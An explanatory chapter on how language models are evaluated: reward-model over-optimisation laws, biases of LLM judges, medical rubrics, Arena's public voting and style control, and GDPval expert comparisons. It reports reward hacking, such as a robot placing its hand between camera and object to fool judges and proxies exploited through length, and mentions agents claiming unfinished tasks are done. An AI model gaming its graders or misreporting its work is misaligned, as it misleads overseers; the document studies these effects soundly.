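Tracing the whole rise and fall with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model chose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised answers against a proxy model and checked how the gold model scored them.

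They measured how far a system had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the system's own answers. This is the same quantity that the drift penalty uses. If d is its square root, the gain in gold score was close to

best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · ln d)

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

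For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so its square root, d, is about 2.4 for the best of 1,000 answers and about 3.2 for the best of 60,000. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain, d(α − βd), peaks at 1.25 when d is α/(2β), or 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers the gain drops to 1.16, even though the chosen answers have higher proxy scores. The researchers settled on this gain formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

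The value of d can't show whether reinforcement learning or best-of-N optimises harder. Reinforcement learning moved the system much further from its starting point for the same improvement, partly because best-of-N only picks answers that the original model could have written.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. A larger system gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

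The drift penalty, which every project since 2019 had relied on, did less than expected. It made training settle earlier but left the gold score at any given distance unchanged, so stopping training sooner would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the proxy can explain why optimizing for it improves answers less than the scores suggest, but not why it makes answers worse. Suppose each answer's proxy score is its real quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal curve with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, because choosing high scores also selects errors that raise the score. But an answer that scores 4 points above average is still 2 points better on average, so with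 errors like these, raising the score always raises the expected quality.

Quality falls only if the proxy is wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the system will then write answers longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues, who give this example, had seen such very long answers in other experiments with InstructGPT. They think errors on unfamiliar answers account for most of β.

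This also explains why it helps to collect new comparisons during training, as Christiano's team had found with Pong. If a team retrains the proxy k times and the system covers an equal part of the distance each time, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(α − β · ln d + β · ln k)

The extra term, β · d · ln k, is the benefit of fresh judgments. Going from one round to four adds about 1.4 · β · d. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Fresh comparisons don't change α, so they don't reduce the loss from random errors.

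The gold model is right by definition in these experiments, so they can measure how far a proxy departs from it but can't include cases where the judge is wrong. An example of such a case is when people watching a robot hand mistakenly thought it had grasped a ball.

### Later work on over-optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge models trained with DPO and similar methods. The models' win rates followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, which suggests that the late decline Rafailov's team noticed in one DPO run was not due to chance. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Length is easy to measure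 and correct, but a system can also exploit other features.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the largest gain that anyone can get from M comparisons is

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to any one prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. If K is too small, the developer wastes some of the data, and if it is too large, the system has room to exploit the proxy.

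The logarithm and the square root make the limit grow very slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38%. This happens for the same reason as in best-of-N sampling, where the best of a million random draws from a normal curve isn't much better than the best of a thousand.

To test the rule, the researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They then recorded each proxy's best result with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these results, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The theory assumes that researchers choose all the pairs in advance. Comparing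 a system's latest answers, as Gao and colleagues recommend, might use the judges' time better.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can compare answers without special training. The developer gives it the prompt, both answers and instructions, and it writes a verdict, often with reasons. It can also score a single answer, or compare an answer with a reference. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six models to the MT-Bench questions.

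| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both chose a winner | 85% | 81% |
| Agreement including ties | 66% | 63% |

The first row is the best known, but it leaves out about a third of the comparisons. The second row includes them and counts GPT-4's verdict as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers. Guessing would give 50% in the first row and 33% in the second.

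GPT-4's higher agreement could mean that it made fewer mistakes than a typical person. If people were right 89% of the time, independently of each other, they would agree with each other 81% of the time, and a judge that was right 94% of the time would agree with them 85% of the time. But a judge that made the same mistakes as people would also agree with them often. Many of the pairs were also easy to judge. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality, and almost always when they were far apart.

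The same study found several biases. The researchers first tested whether the order of the answers affected the verdicts. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 chose the first answer in 75% of cases. Researchers can deal with this bias by asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counting a win only if both verdicts match.

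To test for a preference for length, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

GPT-4 also had trouble judging maths answers, even to problems it could solve. On ten questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times out of 20. It seemed to follow the reasoning in front of it instead of working out the answer. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to six, but it sometimes copied the mistake into its own working. When the researchers had it solve the problem without seeing the answers, and then gave it that solution as a reference, it failed only three times.

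Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models, so Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the judges were really biased towards their own answers.

High agreement on MT-Bench didn't carry over to harder material. On *JudgeBench* (2024), where each pair has one correct and one wrong answer, a judge based on GPT-4o scored 56.6% overall and 75% in its best category.

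### Rankings from unreliable judges

A judge that is often wrong about individual pairs of answers can still rank models well. Remeli and Hardt (2026) showed this in *Correct Looks Better*, using five tests with known answers in subjects such as science and school maths. They had an automated judge, gpt-oss-20b, compare models' answers without seeing the correct ones, then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to its choices. On four of the tests, the resulting ranking put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order.

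This is surprising because in almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some basis other than correctness. Even when the researchers used only these comparisons, the ranking put about 84% of pairs of models in the right order, so the judge was responding to something that better models tend to do.

Part of the explanation is a fault called echo, in which a model repeats itself after its final answer. Remeli and Hardt tested its effect on 500 pairs by adding repeated text to one answer in each pair. Another judge, OpenAI's o3, originally chose the first answer 65% of the time. Adding echo to that answer lowered the figure to 29%, and adding it to the other answer raised it to 81%. When one answer was right and the other wrong, echo had no clear effect.

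Repetition hurt an answer here, although padding a list had helped in the 2023 tests. The two tests used different judges and different kinds of repetition. A longer list can look more thorough, but a stray copy of the question looks like a malfunction. Correcting the scores for length, formatting and the judge's bias toward its own model family barely changed the rankings.

Weaker models produce more echo, so it is a useful clue when measuring models, but it would be a poor training target because a model could learn to stop neatly after a wrong answer. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models trained to win such comparisons, and their results apply only to questions with correct answers.

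### Stories and arguments

Automated judges do less well where quality is a matter of taste. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues had models write short stories from instructions given either all at once or one at a time in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026). For 30 pairs of stories, a person and an automated judge each chose which story followed the instructions better and which was better written, without knowing how the instructions had been given. They agreed on which followed the instructions better for 63% of pairs and on which was better written for 40%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement, they scored 0.54 for instructions and 0.08 for writing.

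The judge's preferences about the writing were fairly stable but didn't match the reviewer's. When the researchers reversed the order of the stories, the judge gave the same verdict about the writing 83% of the time, compared with 77% for the instructions.

Thirty pairs is a small sample, and only one person reviewed each pair, so another person might not have matched that reviewer much better. In a separate part of the study, three people scored 100 stories from 1 to 5 and agreed very little, especially about originality. Their average scores were more useful. Automated scores correlated with these averages, with correlations ranging from 0.44 for originality to 0.63 for structure. An automated judge may therefore be able to detect a difference between two sets of stories even when it can't predict which of two stories a particular reader will prefer.

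Results were similarly modest when models judged arguments. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 openly available models repeat 13,952 comparisons that crowd workers had made between arguments on 20 topics. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, matched the crowd worker's answer 53% of the time. Always giving the crowd's most common answer would have matched about 47% of the time. The Bradley–Terry ranking from Llama's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, and the rankings from two other models had correlations slightly below zero.

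The human choices may partly explain the disagreement, because only one crowd worker judged each pair. The models were consistent, changing their answers in fewer than 8% of cases over three runs. As with the stories, a judge's consistency did not indicate whether it agreed with people.

### How a rubric works

A rubric lists what the judge should look for. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well models answer questions about health. According to TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries and assembled 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a question. Doctors wrote a separate checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. GPT-4.1 checks the answer against the checklist, and the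 result is a score between 0 and 1.

Here is an invented rubric for a question about sudden chest pain, with two possible answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about breathlessness and arm pain | 5 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says it is safe to wait if the pain eases | −8 | No | Yes |
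| Share of the 18 available points | | 72% | 56% |

The rubric shows the reasons for a score, so a doctor who disagrees can point to a criterion that is wrong or weighted too heavily, whereas a reward model outputs only a number. Unlike a ranking, a rubric can also show that every answer is bad. For example, all the models score poorly if none of them tells the patient to call an ambulance.

Breaking results down also shows problems that don't appear in a good average. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, reports that the leading models' average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year. But their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

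The scores are absolute in that they don't depend on the other models, but they depend heavily on the criteria, so a score means little without them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5-thinking, one of its 2025 models, scored 67% on the full test, 46% on a harder selection of conversations and 96% on a version limited to criteria that at least two doctors had validated.

### What a list leaves out

Developers can also use rubric scores as a reward in training, much like the written specifications for each prompt described earlier. Because the criteria are written down, developers can correct one when they see a system exploiting it. But the system gets no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out. Gao and colleagues cite theoretical work in which optimising a proxy that ignores some of what people value can, under certain conditions, cause unlimited harm. The grader is also usually a language model,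 with the weaknesses of any automated judge.

Singh and colleagues checked each story against a list of requirements, such as a particular phrase or ending, that didn't cover structure or originality. In 180 pairs, a story written from complete instructions and one written from instructions given one at a time met the same share of these requirements. An automated judge still scored the stories written from complete instructions 0.24 points higher for structure, on a scale of 1 to 5. A model that receives its instructions one at a time can add each new requirement without making the plot coherent. The judge scored the stories written this way higher for originality. Its scores aren't direct evidence of what readers would think.

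A rubric also has to combine its parts, and most add points. In the chest pain example, answer B keeps more than half the points despite advice that could kill someone. A larger penalty would fix this case, but some judgments can't be expressed as a sum. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, cite a study of how people would prioritise patients for kidney transplants, in which half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. They also prove that for some consistent preferences, predictions from the best weighted sum are about as bad as random guesses. In practice the errors may be smaller. On hotel reviews, a more flexible method predicted overall ratings better than a weighted sum, but the improvement was modest compared with the noise in the ratings.

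### Grading the parts or choosing the whole

People who make an overall choice can take account of thresholds and of qualities that nobody thought to list, but they may each weigh the same qualities differently. Kitch and Shah studied this in reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution and then give an overall rating. They estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three scores into a rating. Under a simplified model of the 2026 conference, applying this shared rule to every review would change nearly 16% of decisions.

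That could be an argument for rubrics, since a paper's fate shouldn't depend on one reviewer's unusual priorities. But a reviewer whose rating departs from the rule may have noticed something the three criteria don't cover, such as that someone else has already published the result.

Asking automated judges to consider individual aspects of an output first hasn't reliably improved their overall choices. Ocampo and colleagues tried prompts that listed aspects of a good argument, such as relevant premises and clear language. Compared with a plain prompt, these raised the best Llama model's correlation with the human ranking from 0.44 to 0.47, but lowered that of a similarly large Qwen model from 0.47 to 0.44. A much smaller Llama model's correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.06. Singh and colleagues had their judge record its view of each component before choosing a story. Its verdicts then changed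 slightly more often when the order of the stories was reversed. These lists were general, though, and a doctor's checklist for one particular conversation gives a judge much more specific guidance.

Scoring answers one at a time can work as well as comparing them. In the 2023 tests, excluding ties, GPT-4's single scores agreed with people 85% of the time, the same rate as its direct comparisons. Single scoring produced more ties, because two answers often got the same score, but it required far fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models.

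Remeli and Hardt found that the better method depends on how much the judge knows. On a test of obscure facts, gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions. It ranked 38% of model pairs in the wrong order when it marked single answers as right or wrong, but only 20% when it compared answers. Three of the four weak judges they tested did better with comparisons. With o3, which could answer 59% of the questions, marking single answers was slightly better. Comparisons are therefore the safer choice for ranking models when nobody knows how good the judge is, as is often true for questions that only the newest models can answer.

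## Public votes and expert head-to-head tests

People still make the comparisons in two of the best-known tests of language models. On Arena's website, any visitor can ask whatever they want and vote on the answers. In GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, professionals compare AI work with another professional's work, taking more than an hour per comparison on average.

### From a question to a score

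A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both models before voting for one, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among Arena's voters, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A filter also removes conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer.

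The site has no ready-made prompts because its designers wanted questions that reflect real use. *Chatbot Arena* reports that the early prompts covered about 600 topics, with the largest making up only 1% of them. Some topics separated models much better than others. In a small test with an automated judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of prompts asking for film recommendations.

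When choosing which models to compare, the designers favoured pairs for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. They gave each vote on a frequently shown pair less weight when fitting the scores. In a simulation based on real votes, random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the models' win rates to a given precision, while this method needed 4,400. For estimating the scores, it needed only about 5% fewer votes.

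To check the quality of the votes, the researchers had graduate students rejudge a sample of the comparisons. The students spent three to five minutes on each and looked up facts. They agreed with the voters between 73% and 83% of the time, and with each other 79% of the time for one pair of models and 90% for the other. Voters and students preferred the same model, but by different margins. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of its comparisons with Llama-2-13b according to the voters, and 87% and 89% according to the two students. This is an Elo lead of about 250 points according to the voters and 330 to 370 according to the students. Quick votes can therefore rank models correctly but understate the gap between them.

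By January 2024, Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Its text ranking alone had more than 9.2 million by November 2026, a third of them on prompts about software and IT services. The voters aren't a cross-section of the public, and some are testing the models instead of using them. In one set of votes, Jung and colleagues found 205 prompts asking how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". People can also manipulate public votes, and since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

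Only 15 points separated first and tenth place in Arena's text ranking in early September 2026. The gap was much wider in its separate web development ranking, which, according to IT之家, ran from 1797 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 1625 for the tenth model. That 172-point gap corresponds to a 73% win rate for GPT-6 Astra against the tenth model. Yet when Arena updated its text ranking on 22 November, no OpenAI model was in the top 15. Arena describes the text ranking as a guide to "everyday chat", and it's a poor way to tell which model can build the best website.

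### Correcting for style

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS asked why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than many users expected. The researchers suspected that voters were responding to long answers and attractive formatting as well as to content. To correct for this, they added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, a method called style control.

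For length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γ · z)))

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of both lengths)

The computer estimates γ, the effect of length on votes, together with the models' scores. It can do this because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, γ is positive. Dividing the length difference by the total length makes a 20-token gap count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

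Suppose A writes 600 tokens, B writes 400, and A wins 60% of the votes. Without the correction, A's score is 0.405 higher than B's, or about 70 Elo points. Here z is 0.2, so if γ is 1, length accounts for 0.2 of the difference. That leaves 0.205, or about 36 points. The corrected model predicts that A would win 55% of the votes if both answers were equally long.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang corrected the rankings for response length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. With all four corrections, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

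The correction can't show why longer answers win. A maths answer that explains each step is longer than one that gives only the result, and it may also be better. In that case, style control takes away credit the model earned. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest randomised experiments, which could show voters the same content at different lengths.

Style also affects votes differently across tasks. Arena now uses style control by default for ordinary chat, but in August 2025 it removed it from its search ranking because length and formatting had different effects there. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes the same technique being used to correct two other biases. In March 2026, the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as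 the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

### The best of 27

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under invented names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this gave a few large companies an unfair advantage, because a company could test many versions and publish only the best score. They examined data on 243 models and about two million comparisons, and found 27 private models from Meta on the main site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025. Google had 10 between January and March.

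This can raise a score even if all the versions are identical. In early September 2026, a model with about 2,900 votes had an interval of ± 11 points, so the random error in its score had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. If a company tests several identical copies and keeps the highest score, that score will be too high on average:

| Copies tested | Average error in the highest score |
|---|---|
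| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3 points |
| 10 | 9 points |
| 27 | 11 points |
| 50 | 13 points |

In practice the versions differ, so part of the gain is real. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, the highest-scoring of 27 would score about 16 points above the average version but truly be only about 8 points better.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from Cohere. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

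Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

Arena's reply is stronger on the size of the effect. The April 2025 version of the paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation draws scores from a normal curve, so its result depends on how wide a curve the researchers chose. The simulation also mixes real differences between versions with luck. Arena's own simulation, which used identical models and real voting data, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each,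 close to the 13 points in the table.

Arena calls this effect minimal, but in early September 2026 an extra 11 points would have lifted the seventh-placed model from 1494 to 1505, level with second place. The advantage fades once the public can use the model, because new votes aren't biased towards the version that got lucky in testing. If a model gets as many new votes as it had in testing, about half the advantage disappears.

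Arena used to publish a model's score after 2,000 votes, including votes cast before the model's release. Since September 2025, it has labelled the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until the model has enough votes from after its release. Readers can see from the label that the score may partly reflect luck, but not how many other versions the company tried. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to do more, including publishing every test result and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

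### A version made for voters

New votes remove an advantage due to luck, but not one gained by tailoring a model to the voters. Arena argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find the version people like best. This is reasonable if that version is the one released to the public, which was not the case in April 2025.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, which puzzled users because the version they could use seemed worse than several models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, explains that Meta had entered a slightly different model, "optimized for conversationality". Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the site. Arena also said, in a statement the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that Meta should have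 made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said on a podcast that the released model had no such tuning and was therefore "further down".

In November 2026, the public version ranked 260th of 427 models. Many of the models ranked above it were newer, but it also ranked below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released about a year before it.

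Part of the experimental version's success came from its tone. Arena extended style control to cover emojis and how positive an answer sounded, as judged by a Google model. The experimental Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3 then fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. The correction for tone has the same weakness as the one for length, since a friendly answer may also be a better one.

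Willison thought Arena's first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* missed the main point. Arena had emphasised that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that companies could quietly discard dozens of other scores, which encourages them to build models for the ranking and hides how well the unreleased models did.

### Unequal shares of the votes

Companies also learn from the prompts and votes their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data, OpenAI 20.4%, and all models with publicly available weights, including fully open-source ones, a combined 38.6%. This imbalance came partly from how often the site showed each model. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the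 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Developers also have unequal access to prompts. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt the model receives, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample.

To test how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained models on the same number of examples but varied how many came from Arena. Raising Arena's share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks changed little. Arena objected that an automated judge scores Arena-Hard, so the experiment shows nothing about human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard's results closely match the public ranking. But a test can match the ranking of existing models and still overstate the gain from training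 on similar prompts. The experiment shows that training on Arena's data helps models with similar prompts, but not how many more human votes they would win.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were secret. Arena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four on the main site, all submitted for their study, but Arena's figure includes models that work with images. Arena said it deliberately shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

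Some of the apparent disagreement is about definitions. Arena criticised the paper for reporting that open models received only about 9% of the data, and put the figure at 40.9%. The paper's 9% covers only fully open-source models. Its total for all open models is 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Both sides have a stake in the ranking. Arena depends on the companies it ranks. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing how rarely the site showed one of their own models.

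### A ranking that became a business

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has since become a company. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by its law firm, Cooley. Preqin, an investment data provider, reports that Arena raised another $200 million in October.

Arena makes its money by selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how their models perform with its users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this income had reached a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026, more than triple the rate in December. Customers pay for what they use, so income could fall quickly if they stopped ordering evaluations. This gives Arena a financial reason to keep them happy, though it doesn't show that paying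 customers rank higher.

Arena has also begun measuring things that a vote between two answers can't capture. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The ranking is based on what happens in real sessions, including whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to ask again. In October it added the Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as taking unauthorised actions or claiming that an unfinished task is done.

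Some of the formulas behind these measures have already needed fixing. One was meant to measure how well an agent responds to correction, but at first it counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Agents could therefore earn credit only by first making mistakes, and more mistakes gave them more chances to earn it. In September 2026, Arena changed the formula to score every turn that could be assessed.

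Another formula measured how quickly agents recovered from failed commands, and it too gave no credit for avoiding failures. Its rules also misclassified some results, such as counting a search that found nothing as a failure. In October, Arena replaced the rules with an automated judge and began counting failures per command. Many models moved in that ranking as a result, although the models themselves hadn't changed.

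### An hour for each comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can do the work of experienced professionals. It covers 44 occupations, all done mostly on a computer, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours, and some take weeks. The outputs may be reports, spreadsheets, slide decks, design files or videos, so no single formula could score them all.

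For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation received the request, any supporting files and two or more anonymous pieces of finished work. They ranked the work and explained their choices in detail. A model's score was based on comparisons between its work and a human expert's.

| | Arena's text ranking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the task | The voter | A professional in the occupation |
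| Who judges | Any visitor | Other professionals in the occupation |
| Opponent | Another model | A human expert |
| Result | A score relative to other models | How often the model matches or beats the expert |

The human opponent gives GDPval a fixed standard that Arena lacks, so the results would fall if every AI model became worse.

The researchers tested seven models. Each did every task three times, and three expert human judges compared each attempt with a human expert's work, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with work rated at least as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

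The figure counts a tie as a win for the model, whereas Arena counts it as half a win. If a model were as good as the experts and 10% of comparisons were ties, it would score 55%, so a result just under 50% is further from equality than it looks. The number of tasks also limits the figure's precision. Nine judgments about the same task provide less information than judgments about nine different tasks, and the margin of error could be from about 2 to 7 percentage points.

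Expert judges agreed with each other 71% of the time, no higher than the rates for summaries and chatbot answers, despite their experience and the time they took. This may be because competent professionals want different things from a report. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

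Appearance mattered to the experts as well. Claude did especially well on layout and on formats such as slides and spreadsheets, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, including black squares in more than half of its PDF files. The researchers wrote a prompt telling the model to check its work and look at the finished pages, which eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. The gain shows how much experts' preferences can depend on presentation, though a client might reasonably reject a report full of black squares.

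GDPval's judges explained their choices in writing, which helped show why an answer lost. A judge might write that the answer ignored a supporting file, whereas an Arena vote records only the loss. In the researchers' analysis of four models' losses, the most common reason for preferring the human's work was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions.

GDPval makes the job simpler than it usually is. Each request contains all the necessary background, and the model has one attempt, with no chance to ask questions. In a separate experiment, performance fell when requests contained less context. GDPval also excludes work that depends on talking to colleagues, using specialised commercial software or handling personal data.

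Expert comparisons are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so OpenAI trained an automated judge and made it available to the public. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. But Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human judges and don't provide automated results for every task. GDPval scores from the automated judge and GDPval scores from experts are therefore different measurements.

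The 2025 results are now a historical baseline. By November 2026, Claude Opus 4.1 had fallen to 92nd place in Arena's text ranking, or 86th with extended reasoning. But it still ranked above the other models from the original GDPval test, so public voters, who judged quickly, agreed with the experts, who took longer, about which of those models was best.

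## What human judges miss and what they over-reward

Quick voters and careful experts can prefer the same model and still miss the same flaw. For example, in OpenAI's 2017 work on learning from comparisons, people judged videos of a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. Instead, the robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

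A flat image gives little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. The judges weren't careless, and more judges wouldn't have helped, because they would have watched the same clips from the same angle. The researchers kept the same method of judging but added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate and solved the problem.

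A comparison measures how good an output looks to a particular judge with the evidence available. Judges may give too much credit to features that are easy to see and overrate outputs whose faults are hard to see.

### Length and formatting

Judges can easily see that an answer is long and neatly laid out, but checking whether it is correct takes work. Longer answers had an advantage in Arena's votes and in Stiennon's summary comparisons, though they may also have been more useful.

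Questions with known answers are a better test of human judges. Jung and colleagues selected 2,143 maths comparisons from Arena's 2025 votes in which two language models grading the answers agreed on whether each was correct. In 23% of these comparisons, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. The remaining 26% probably includes some ties. Voters tended to make mistakes when a problem involved complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

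When both maths answers were right, voters still chose a winner 56% of the time, which is reasonable if one explanation is clearer. Half of the winning answers were concise and 48% elaborated beyond the minimum. The two traits were about equally common among the answers overall, so neither seems to have had a clear advantage. This suggests that voters don't simply reward length in maths.

Long answers are a bigger problem when they contain errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) cites a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human's 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. But people chose the human's answer more often, and most of the ChatGPT answers they preferred may have been correct.

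Style control can remove the average effect of length from a ranking, but it doesn't help voters identify which of two calculations is wrong, whereas a calculator could.

### Confident answers

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people trust an answer more when it is worded confidently. First, one group of crowdworkers scored 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and a second group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a single overall score can hide them.

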